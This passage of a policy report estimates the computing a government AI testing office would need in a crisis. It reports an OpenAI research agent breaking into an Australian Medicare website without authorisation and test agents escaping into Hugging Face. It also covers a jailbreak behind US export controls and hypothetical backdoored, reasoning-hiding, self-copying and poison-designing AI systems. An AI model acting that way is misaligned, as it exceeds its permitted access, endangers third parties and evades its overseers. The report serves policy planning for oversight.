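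| Part of the reserve | The 2021 blueprint | Public evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programme office | Permanent, $2 million a year | Pilot office with a named manager in March 2025; no published budget |
| Shared platform | $2 million a year | None announced |
| Computing capacity | 20% extra at member agencies | No machines or purchases announced |
| Agreements with providers | Signed before a crisis | None announced |
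| Rules for activation | Written in advance | Undecided at the 2024 exercise |
| Exercises | At least one a year | One, in August 2024 |
| Oversight | Separate federal body and advisory board | Neither listed |

The federal budget supplement of May 2026 supports this account. Its section on computing infrastructure does not mention the reserve, and its main spending tables have no separate line for it. These omissions are weak evidence about the office, because a $2 million programme could easily be included in a larger total. They are better evidence about the extra capacity, which would cost far more and would be hard to leave out of a description of the government's computing plans.

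The supplement also shows that the administration asked for less computing money overall, with about $1.4 billion for large systems and their software in the 2026 fiscal year, a quarter less than the estimate for 2025. The National Science Foundation's part would fall from $206.6 million to $40.3 million. Congress does not have to follow the president's request, so actual spending may have been higher. But an agency facing a proposed cut of four-fifths is unlikely to volunteer for 20% more capacity. The supplement lists Michael Kratsios, who took IBM's call in March 2020, as chair of the council that published it.

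Outside government, the New York Academy of Sciences runs the International Science Reserve, a network that aims to prepare scientists for crises. Participants in the 2024 exercise listed it as a possible user of federal computers, so it would add to the demand for surge compute. Although it is sometimes described as a successor to the Consortium, there is no clear evidence that it could supply much compute.

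The National Science Foundation is making a different federal programme permanent, Government Executive (2026) reported in September. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource began in January 2024 as a pilot that was due to end in January 2026. It gives researchers access to computers and other help from companies including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. The supercomputing centres in San Diego and Texas, which both supported COVID-19 research, will lead its new operations centre.

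This programme serves ordinary research, so it does not replace the reserve. It could still help in an emergency, because much of the Consortium's speed came from XSEDE's existing staff and software for handling requests. A permanent operations centre could do similar work if the computers' owners agreed. Because researchers use the programme every year, its value is also easier to demonstrate than that of a reserve that might go unused for a decade.

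OpenAI has asked Congress for something larger. In a letter to congressional leaders on 26 May 2026, its head of global affairs called for "strategic compute", meaning chips, data centres, power and technical staff that the government would control and keep ready to run the most advanced AI models (Lehane, 2026). He repeated the comparison with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve but did not mention the NSCR. His example of good preparation was Los Alamos National Laboratory, which was able to run an OpenAI model for national security research because it already had a suitable supercomputer.

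In one respect, Lehane's proposal would suit an AI crisis better than the 2021 blueprint, because the government would have machines that could run advanced models securely without waiting for researchers to submit proposals. But OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in the government buying computers for models like its own. The letter is also about national security agencies and cyber defenders in general, and includes no suggestion of how a small testing office would get a share of the machines when larger agencies wanted them too.

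## What did governments lack in the AI alarms of 2026?

In the main AI alarms of 2026, governments lacked access to models, timely information and clear legal authority. There is little sign that a shortage of computers held them back. In the spring, new models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved unusually good at breaking into computer systems. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The same month, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government did not hear about it until September. None of these events did much direct damage, so they are an imperfect guide to a real crisis. But in each, officials had to judge an unfamiliar AI system quickly.

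### A model that few agencies could use

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in a system often used to run firewalls, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running that system by connecting to it.

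OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same spring. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, considers the two models a significant jump in AI's ability to carry out large cyberattacks without human help, and writes that the government was largely unprepared despite more than a year of warning. The White House hastily set up a task force of several agencies, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called the heads of banks to an improvised meeting.

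CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had to advise hospitals, power companies and other essential services. Anthropic had briefed it on what Mythos could do, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that CISA did not have the model and so could not check this itself. CAISI was reportedly testing the model, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects military networks, was using it. The NSA had access even though its parent department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Treasury was still negotiating for access, while JPMorganChase, one of the banks it oversees, had been a partner from the first day.

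CISA waited about nine weeks for access to Mythos Preview. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials negotiating for civilian agencies, but technology chiefs in those agencies heard almost nothing from his office. Anthropic briefed them itself in early May, Defense One (2026) reported. White House officials were still discussing CISA's access in June, according to Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026). CISA got the model around 10 June, but Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported that Cairncross's office had still not set clear rules for using it.

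The agency had also lost more than a third of its staff, and the president had proposed cutting its budget by up to $707 million. Axios could not establish whether the staff losses and proposed cuts had slowed CISA's efforts to get Mythos. Having fewer staff would in any case have limited what CISA could do with the results, since people have to confirm each flaw and contact the organisations at risk.

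Computing was less of a problem because companies run such models for their users. Mythos ran on machines belonging to Anthropic or its cloud partners, and users sent it work over the internet, so an agency that got access also got the computing, provided somebody paid for it. If a national laboratory had lent CISA a supercomputer in April, it would not have helped, because CISA did not have the model weights.

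### The export controls of June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government order barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was an ordinary commercial product available to hundreds of millions of people.

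The order did not detail the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safety rules. The company said it had received only verbal evidence. The jailbreak apparently consisted of asking Fable to read a particular set of program files and fix any flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

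Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but a testing office could have checked its claim without a supercomputer by giving the same files to several models and comparing the results. It would have been much harder to find out whether some other jailbreak could unlock all of Fable's hacking skills. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards without finding such a jailbreak.

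CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Chris Fall, then CAISI's head, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the tests had little effect on the decision. The Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, formally imposed the controls, but the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. By October, Anthropic was offering a Mythos model to vetted security teams again.

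CAISI had been losing influence for months. In April the White House removed its new leader, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Ted Budd (2026) protested in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. He also described an executive order of 2 June that told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The order let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Budd wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together.

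CAISI therefore had access to the model and enough computing to run at least some tests, but nobody in the government or the AI companies was legally obliged to listen to it. More GPUs might have let it test more thoroughly or finish sooner, but officials could still have ignored the results. More striking evidence might have had more influence, but the accounts of the decision suggest that politics mattered more.

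### The Medicare breach

The Australian government could not respond because it did not know anything had happened. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get unpublished data from a national health institute, it turned to a website that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the site's server carry out its instructions without a password, then read internal files and settings and created a small test file.

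The table uses emails and text messages released to parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) put in order. The last row comes from Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare website | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | up to 54 |
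| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the site | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the security flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. Its email went to an address where the public can send tips about security problems. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the unauthorised access and concedes that the company should have handled its response better.

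On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, drew attention to a test in which OpenAI's models had got into Hugging Face, a website where researchers share AI models. An OpenAI agent had been inside the Medicare site five weeks earlier, but the directorate gave no sign of knowing this. The Australian authorities knew that test agents could escape, but this was not much use without a report of where the agents had gone.

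The nine days inside the government had different causes. A weekend passed before staff began to check that the flaw was real. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found that the government's procedures worked well for deliberate attacks but were not designed for an incident of this kind. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early on.

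The review recommends that the government consider making AI companies report such incidents within a fixed time. It also suggests exchanging staff with the companies, which can see the most about how their models behave. Its executive summary calls for better coordination and stronger cyber defences, including more use of AI, but not for more computing power to test models. The government has since planned a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

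Extra computers could not have helped Australia's AI Safety Institute, the local counterpart of CAISI, during the three months when it knew nothing about the incident. Even afterwards, it would presumably have needed OpenAI's help to study an agent that existed only inside the company. The damage was small, and Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, said the agent had reached only combined medical statistics, not individual records. A similar delay after an agent had entered a hospital network could have been disastrous.

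### What Anthropic gave defenders

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched with its Mythos Preview model, is probably the closest AI counterpart to the Consortium. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. It also gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

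The company promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. After that, participants would pay $25 for each million tokens (words or parts of words) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced. At those prices, $100 million would buy 4 trillion input tokens or 800 billion output tokens. Split evenly among the first 50 or so organisations, it would come to about $2 million each.

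Like the Consortium's petaflops, the $100 million is the amount offered, which may differ from the amount used. It is also valued at Anthropic's own prices, so the computing probably cost the company less. Still, the donation was large, ten times what Congress gave CAISI for the year, and recipients could use the computing immediately.

| | The Consortium | Project Glasswing |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | 11 founding organisations, later 43 | Anthropic |
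| What users received | Time on many kinds of computer, and expert help | Use of one restricted model |
| Who chose the users | Panels of scientists and computer owners | Anthropic |
| Cost to users | Free | Free up to a limit, then a price per token |
| Typical user | University research group | Company or group that maintains important software |
| Confidential work | Not supported | Details of flaws withheld until repaired |

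Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had all donated computing time to the Consortium. In 2026 they were among the partners that received access to a particular AI model. They needed that access even though they owned or made enormous numbers of GPUs, because more hardware could not replace the model. In the Consortium, no single owner was indispensable because a matching panel could often move a project from one supercomputer to another.

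Glasswing's users could act on what they found, an advantage that most of the Consortium's projects lacked. A company that found a flaw in its own software could fix it without persuading a health agency or finding a laboratory. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 2 June that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The project then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

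The slowest part of the work was now checking flaws, reporting them and repairing the software. The drug searches of 2020 had the same difficulty, since computers could suggest molecules much faster than chemists could test them. Mythos could write repairs as well as find flaws, but somebody still had to check that each repair worked and get it onto the machines that needed it. Many open-source programs depend on a few volunteers, who could easily receive more reports than they could read.

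Glasswing was less successful as a model for helping governments. CISA was not among the first recipients, and no outside panel could add it. Anthropic talked with American officials but chose the participants itself, which would be awkward if its own model were under investigation. The company has suggested that an independent body linking companies and governments might eventually be better suited to run such work.

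In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into an expanded programme with three levels of access, and security teams can apply to join. Open applications bring the programme closer to the Consortium's method, though Anthropic still decides on them. A testing office would also need permissions that most defenders do not. It might have to test the model with its safeguards removed or examine records of other people's use, and credits alone would not allow either.

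### Could computing have been short without anyone noticing?

Government offices may have lacked computing without noticing, because they planned only the tests they could afford. Suppose an office has enough money for 100 attempts to jailbreak a model, makes them and finds nothing. It will report that it finished its test, and nobody will record the 10,000 further attempts that a richer office would have made, one of which might have worked.

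IFP's study of CAISI gives this objection some support. A model often performs much better with the right software around it, such as tools for running programs and checking its own work, so testers have to try many arrangements to find out what it can do. IFP expects a minimal version of CAISI to manage basic tests, while a well-funded one could run more of them, more often. But IFP's budget for the well-funded version sets computing at only 8% of the cost of staff and overheads. IFP consulted leading testing organisations, and it had little reason to understate the cost of computing because it was arguing for much more money. However, the estimate is for routine work and includes no separate sum for an emergency.

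Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. UK AISI's larger computing budget may have contributed to this difference, but it also has more than three times CAISI's staff and closer links with the rest of its government. The companies may also not have listed everything CAISI told them.

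The administration had restricted what CAISI could publish, so it is also unsurprising that nobody heard it complain about a lack of GPUs. Officials elsewhere complained, mostly anonymously, that they lacked guidance and access. Their complaints make it somewhat more likely that these were the worst problems, but an office that cannot get a model cannot find out whether it also lacks the computing power to test it properly.

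A worse crisis could quickly expose the second problem. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. If one of these models were open-weight, governments would get access to it at the same time as everyone else. No company could switch it off everywhere, the way Anthropic switched off Fable. Governments might also have to find their own machines to run it, if no company were willing to run it for them.

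Many others would be looking for computing at the same time. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. Its $100 million in credits is worth about $2 million for each early participant, but would come to only $500 each if split among 200,000. Testing offices might have to compete for GPUs with the hospitals and power companies they were trying to protect.

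Australia might also have needed a great deal of computing to check OpenAI's findings about the Medicare breach, which OpenAI discovered while reviewing billions of agent runs. If investigators had obtained the records of one billion runs, averaging 10,000 tokens each, an AI model would have had to read 10 trillion tokens to cover them all. At the price of Mythos Preview, the reading alone would cost $250 million. Using a cheaper model and a simple search for government web addresses would greatly reduce the cost, perhaps to an amount that a small office could pay. But such a search finds only what investigators already know to look for, and a thorough check for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour would need far more computing.

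## What would a government AI body need extra computing for, and how much?

In the first days of an AI crisis, a government office could do most of its testing with a few hundred GPUs or a few hundred thousand dollars' worth of access to a company's model. Much larger jobs, such as searching all of a company's records, looking for software flaws across a whole economy or training a new model, could each cost more than CAISI's annual budget.

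### Seven crises and the work they would create

*Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), from the Institute for Law & AI, describes seven crises that its researchers considered plausible within two to five years. It is mostly about finding enough experts, so it does not estimate computing needs. But it describes what the experts would do in each crisis, which gives a fair idea of what they would have to run.

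In one example, regional power grid operators use an AI model to detect cyberattacks. Just after a foreign government invades an American ally, power flows begin to fluctuate, but the model reports no problems and stops flagging a kind of probe it used to catch. The operators suspect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular signal triggers. Turning the model off would leave them with older, separate systems at a dangerous time. Experts would search the logs, try to find the trigger, check whether other infrastructure had the same fault and help plan a replacement.

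The other six crises are just as varied:

- A commercial model works out secret details of American spy satellites from public information.
- A military warning system raises false alarms and hides its reasoning.
- An American espionage agent escapes from a test and copies itself across the internet.
- Hackers steal a model that is good at biological design and publish its weights.
- Someone jailbreaks a company's model and uses it to make a new pathogen.
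- An agent at a drug company designs a poison and looks for people to put it in a reservoir.

The same few tasks recur. The times and sizes in the table are rough estimates, most of which are derived below. A server here means a computer with eight GPUs.

| Task | What the office needs | Where the work must run | Time allowed | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a closed model | Access, ideally with safeguards off | The maker's service | 1 to 3 days | 20 to 60 billion tokens |
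| Running a leaked or open-weight model | The weights and a set of tests | Any suitable GPUs; a secure site if the tests are secret | 1 to 7 days | 20 billion tokens: 46 servers for a day or 7 for a week |
| Reproducing an incident | The exact model, its instructions and tools, and a copy of the network | The maker's machines or an isolated site | Up to 2 weeks | 10 billion tokens |
| Searching logs | Records from the company or the victim | Usually where the records already are | Days | 10 billion to 10 trillion tokens |
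| Checking a fix | The repaired model and the original tests | Same place as the original test | 1 to 3 days | 0.3 to 60 billion tokens |
| Finding and patching software flaws | Program code, a model good at hacking, and people to check repairs | The model maker's service or a secure cloud | Weeks | 5 trillion tokens |
| Retraining a model | The weights; for a new model, the training data too | A training cluster | Days to adjust a model, months to build one | 128 GPUs for half a day, or 16,000 for two months |

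Access to a closed model comes with the computing to run it, as CISA found with Mythos, so borrowed machines would be most useful for a leaked or open-weight model. Once thieves have published a model's weights, a testing office gains little by hiding its own copy, so an ordinary cloud might be secure enough for the weights. But some tests may have to stay on a government machine, because detailed questions about making a pathogen could be as sensitive as the answers.

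A single server can often hold a large model. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 405 billion weights. Stored at one byte each, they take up 405 gigabytes, which fits in the 640 gigabytes of memory on a server with eight Nvidia H100s, a common type of GPU. At two bytes each, they would need two servers. An office therefore needs many servers mainly to run many tests at once.

Reproducing an incident takes less computing but more preparation. Running one situation 1,000 times at 10 million tokens per run would use 10 billion tokens. Engineers would first have to build a realistic copy of the network and obtain the version of the model that caused the trouble. In the military example, the system kept learning from live data and its weights drifted over several months, so investigators would want saved copies from different dates to see when its behaviour changed.

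### Estimating the cost of a test

The size of a test is a simple product:

tokens = models × tasks × attempts × tokens per attempt

Suppose an office wants to know whether two models can break into hospital computers. It sets 500 tasks, lets each model try every task ten times, and allows 2 million tokens per attempt. The test uses up to 2 × 500 × 10 × 2 million = 20 billion tokens. At $10 per million tokens, it costs up to $200,000.

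If the office ran the models on borrowed machines, the number of servers it needed would depend on their speed. At an illustrative 5,000 tokens a second, a server would process 432 million tokens a day, so about 46 servers, or 370 GPUs, could finish the test in one day. At 1,000 tokens a second the office would need about 230 servers, and at 20,000 about 12. The actual speed depends on the model, the chips and how many requests the server handles at once.

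The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* cites a similar, independent estimate from researchers who thought a cluster for testing advanced models would need 128 to 512 GPUs.

The example's price of $20 per attempt is easier to check. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts with nine models and nine benchmarks, or $1.84 per attempt. But these benchmarks are not emergency tests of hacking, and some cost far more than others. One run of GAIA, for instance, can cost $2,829 with a leading model, so ten runs on each of two such models would cost about $57,000.

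Token prices vary almost as widely. GLM-5.2 costs $4.40 per million output tokens, according to Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI. Mythos Preview costs $125 per million output tokens and $25 per million input tokens. The table applies these prices to the same 10,000 attempts.

| Price used | Cost of 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| Leaderboard average, $1.84 per attempt | $18,400 |
| GLM-5.2, charging every token at the output price | $88,000 |
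| Illustrative price, $10 per million tokens | $200,000 |
| Mythos Preview, with nine-tenths of the tokens as input | $700,000 |

Even the highest of these is a small sum for a government in an emergency, and it may be well above the provider's own computing costs. Arize quotes an analyst who argued that, if GLM-5.2 is profitable at $4.40, companies charging several times as much could have margins above 90%. This is speculative, but it suggests that donating a $200,000 test could cost a company perhaps $20,000 in computing.

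The software around the model can matter more than the price. Hugging Face describes tests in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold, depending on how the testers set up the agent. An office that had already found an efficient setup might save more in a crisis than it could hope to receive in donated computing. It would also have to make sure the cheap setup did not lead it to underestimate what the model could do.

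### Longer attempts

The last number in the formula is the most uncertain. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that modest limits on computing make models look less capable at hacking than they are. It has since tried much larger limits in software engineering, mathematics and healthcare too, and found that tests with a fixed limit can also underestimate models in those fields. An agent that fails after 2 million tokens might succeed if the tester let it continue.

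If the office in the example allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, the test would grow from 20 billion tokens to a trillion. At $10 per million tokens, that would cost $10 million, two-thirds of CAISI's budget for the 2026 fiscal year. On borrowed machines, the test would occupy about 330 servers for a week.

The office could avoid most of this expense by working in stages, as the drug searches of 2020 did. It could run all 500 tasks with the low limit, then repeat 20 important ones with the high limit. The second stage would use 2 × 20 × 10 × 100 million = 40 billion tokens, bringing the total to 60 billion and the cost to $600,000. However, the staff might choose the wrong 20. They would probably want to include some tasks on which the models failed badly at first, since those might need more time.

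### Rare failures

The number of attempts matters most when the danger is rare. If a model does something dangerous with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A behaviour that occurs once in 100 attempts has a 10% chance of appearing in ten, and the office would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. For a model with hundreds of millions of users, even a failure rate far below one in 100 could be serious. According to Hugging Face, repeating ordinary agent tests often enough for reliable statistics already multiplies their cost by eight or more.

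The same reasoning applies when a company says it has fixed a problem. If the office tries *n* times to reproduce the problem and never succeeds, it can be about 95% confident that the problem occurs in less than 3/*n* of attempts. Showing that a jailbreak works less than once in 10,000 attempts would take 30,000 attempts without a success. If each attempt is a short conversation of 10,000 tokens, the test uses 300 million tokens and costs about $3,000. If each is an agent task of 2 million tokens, the test uses 60 billion tokens and costs $600,000.

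This assumes that the attempts resemble what attackers will do, but a determined attacker will try something that was not in the test. The office might have to spend longer inventing new attacks than running the old ones. It would also have to repeat some ordinary tasks to check that the repair had not made the grid's defensive model ignore real attacks.

### Searching the records

Logs can be much larger than tests because they record what millions of users and agents did. Reading the 10 trillion tokens in the billion agent runs imagined for the Medicare breach would cost $250 million with Mythos Preview. It would cost $44 million at GLM-5.2's price for output tokens, though input tokens are usually cheaper. If each server processed 5,000 tokens a second, the job would take about 3,300 servers a week. Models read text faster than they write it, so a few hundred servers might be enough.

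If a search for suspicious addresses or commands ruled out 99% of the runs, 100 billion tokens would remain, which would cost at most $440,000 to read with GLM-5.2. Investigators could also read a random sample to look for things they had not thought of. A sample of a million runs would cost at most $44,000 to read and would contain about 100 examples of a misbehaviour that occurred once in 10,000 runs. It would almost certainly miss a single break-in, which would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included.

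In most of the seven crises, investigators would want to begin both kinds of search within hours. Copying the records to a government supercomputer might take longer than reading them, and the records could contain private conversations or classified information. Sending the investigators and their software to the records would often make more sense.

### Finding flaws across an economy

In the cyber crises, a government would also urgently need to find and repair weaknesses before someone exploited them. For example, examining 10,000 important programs, with 100 attempts on each and 5 million tokens per attempt, would take 5 trillion tokens and cost $50 million at $10 per million tokens. Doing this in 30 days would require about 390 servers. Writing and testing the repairs would add to the cost.

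British spending gives some idea of whether the example is realistic. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy. That is about $94 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which is of the same order as the example, though it has to cover more than tokens.

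Britain gave this job to a new centre rather than to UK AISI, which seems sensible because the work requires contacts with thousands of software owners and a way to get repairs installed, as CISA has in the United States. A testing office could help by testing which model is best at the task and how much each flaw costs to find. If it had to do the whole job itself, it would need far more computing than all its other crisis work would require.

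### Adjusting or replacing a model

Retraining can mean making a small adjustment or building a whole new model, which takes far more computing. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Adjusting Llama 3.1 405B with a billion tokens of new examples would take 6 × 405 billion × 1 billion, or about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations. If each GPU managed 400 trillion operations a second, 128 GPUs would finish in 13 hours. An office with a small cluster could do this several times while looking for a repair.

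Meta trained the original model on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 15,000 times as much computing. The Federation of American Scientists puts Meta's cluster at 16,000 H100 GPUs, which by the same calculation would need about 66 days. A government could not repeat that training during a crisis unless it was prepared to wait for months, and for a closed model it would also need the company's data and engineers.

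Adjusting the system might not be enough in the power grid example. The Institute for Law & AI expects the experts to plan for a full replacement, because they might never be sure they had removed the whole backdoor. In the meantime, they would design ways for people to override the system. The operators would more likely replace it with an existing model from another company than wait for someone to train a new one.

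### Where more GPUs would help little

Finding the backdoor's trigger could be very hard with any amount of computing. There are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-word triggers in a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and trying them all at a million guesses a second would take about 10 billion years. The investigators in the example succeed by examining the model's internal workings and supply chain, and by noticing that the trouble began around the time of the invasion. They need the model's weights and good intelligence more than a larger cluster.

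Staff time would be a more ordinary limit. IFP points out that testers have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn whether it really solved a problem or failed because the question was faulty. If reading one attempt took half an hour, 10,000 attempts would take 5,000 hours, or more than six weeks for 20 people working 40-hour weeks. CAISI had slightly over 20 staff when the Institute for Law & AI described it, and some of them worked on other things.

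AI models can do most of this reading, though this uses more tokens, and the staff could check a sample of 200 attempts in less than a day. This would work well for routine results but is riskier if the model under investigation is good at deception and the model doing the reading has similar weaknesses. Someone still has to decide what the results mean and explain them to officials.

The government could not quickly hire more people to do this. Even its faster hiring procedures usually take three to six months, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and a security clearance can take longer. Surge compute would be most useful to an office that already had enough trained staff or had arranged in advance to borrow them. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff, could probably make better use of 1,000 extra GPUs at short notice than CAISI could.

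### What the offices can afford

CAISI's budget for the 2026 fiscal year was about $15 million. Congress provided $10 million, and IFP counts another $5 million, which is half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The loan covered only the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, so CAISI has probably had less to spend since October.

CAISI's $10 million was a small part of the $55 million that Congress provided for NIST's work on AI, as Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups noted when they asked for more in April. The administration has requested a large increase for 2027. IFP puts the request at $27 million, while NIST's own budget office puts it at $28 million, up from $11 million (Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*). CAISI would grow even though the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by about $115 million.

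Congress had not settled the matter by early December. The temporary law funding the government expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

| Office or proposal | Money | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal year 2026 | about $15 million | Ended in September |
| CAISI, fiscal year 2027 | $27 million or $28 million | Requested |
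| House bill to give CAISI a legal basis | $20 million a year | Passed by a committee in June |
| UK AISI | £66 million a year (about $89 million) | Current, before a promised increase |
| IFP's smaller and larger versions of CAISI | $26 million or $84 million a year | Proposed |
| Federation of American Scientists' CAISI+ | $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up | Proposed |

The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks its $20 million is too little and that CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He had proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the proposal because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would require. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that CAISI could use more money and talked mainly about recruiting experts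 who could earn much more in the private sector.

A $200,000 test would cost just over 1% of CAISI's $15 million annual budget, so CAISI could pay for one in an emergency. A trillion-token test would leave it with little money for anything else that year, and the $50 million search for software flaws would cost more than three years' budget. The 2027 request would pay for several ordinary tests but would do little to help CAISI pay for the largest jobs.

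In an emergency, CAISI might find money elsewhere. IFP suggests that the Commerce Department could use its Non-Recurring Expenses Fund, which typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year, for surge capacity. Other agencies could also pay CAISI to test models for them. These arrangements would cover a $10 million test if senior officials approved them quickly, but they would not help CAISI find available GPUs.

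UK AISI is in a stronger position, even without counting the additional £120 million that the Treasury announced in October, which may cover several years. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion of publicly owned computing. This resembles permanent surge compute, because the institute can use the machines ahead of others without owning them.

The October announcement also showed that AI companies will supply extensive access to their models when a project suits them. OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million in model credits to a new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity. At $10 per million tokens, that would pay for about 27 trillion tokens, or more than 1,300 tests like the one in the example. However, the credits are for the laboratory, not for testing the companies' own models in a crisis.

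### Why two proposals for CAISI cost such different amounts

IFP estimates that a fully equipped CAISI would cost $84 million a year. It starts with the cost of staff and overheads and adds 10% for contractors and 8% for computing, which implies about $71 million for staff and overheads and $5.7 million for computing. At $10 per million tokens, $5.7 million would buy 570 billion tokens, enough for a 20-billion-token test roughly every two weeks but not for a single trillion-token test.

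The same method gives the smaller, $26 million version about $1.8 million for computing. The same share of CAISI's $15 million would have been about $1 million, enough for five of the smaller tests. These sums are for routine work, and in a crisis the office might have to do a year's testing in a month.

The Federation of American Scientists asks for $67 million to $155 million a year, a range that includes IFP's figure. Its proposal differs mainly in the $155 million to $275 million it requests to set up the new centre. Only a small part of that would be for GPUs. Even if each one cost $50,000, including its share of the server and network, 512 would cost $25.6 million, about a sixth of $155 million. Most of the rest would presumably pay for the building, its security and the research needed to make it secure enough.

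The federation wants this security because some tests require the model's weights. Testers may need to examine the model's inner workings or remove its safeguards, and a thief who copied the weights would have the whole model. The proposed centre would have a core with no connection to outside networks, designed to keep out the most capable foreign governments. This is the highest of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The federation cites the firm Gladstone AI's view that no existing data centre or AI company has reached this level.

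That last point can also be used against the proposal, because if AI companies cannot protect their own weights, foreign spies could steal them from the companies and ignore the government's expensive copy. But the centre would also hold secret test material that the companies do not have, such as questions about nuclear weapons. And a government that collected several companies' best models would create a very attractive target, so it would be hard to justify keeping them all in an ordinary data centre.

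The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because IFP's makes sense if CAISI mostly tests models through their makers' services or on machines that somebody else has secured, and the federation's makes sense if CAISI must be able to hold the weights itself. A government could start with the amount IFP proposes and add the secure core later. It might also use the Department of Energy's secure sites, as the federation suggests for the early stages. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a summary of the same plan, says the most classified work would need Energy or Defense Department facilities in any case.

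The federation also wants the centre's director to be able to warn the president directly, which requires legal authority more than money. CAISI may already have moved in that direction. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal arrangement could speed up a warning, but it might also make CAISI's findings look less independent.

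Only part of the federation's plan could wait for an emergency. Under its timetable, security research and procurement for the secure core would start within six months, but construction would begin only after 12 to 18 months. A secure core therefore could not be built in a week, even if everyone were willing to help. The less sensitive tests could use a second pool of machines at national laboratories, and for a crisis the federation suggests talking to the pilot office of the National Strategic Computing Reserve. In the example above, that pool would need about 46 servers for a day, or around 330 for a week if the agents needed much longer attempts.

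## Who has suitable machines now, and could they be freed?

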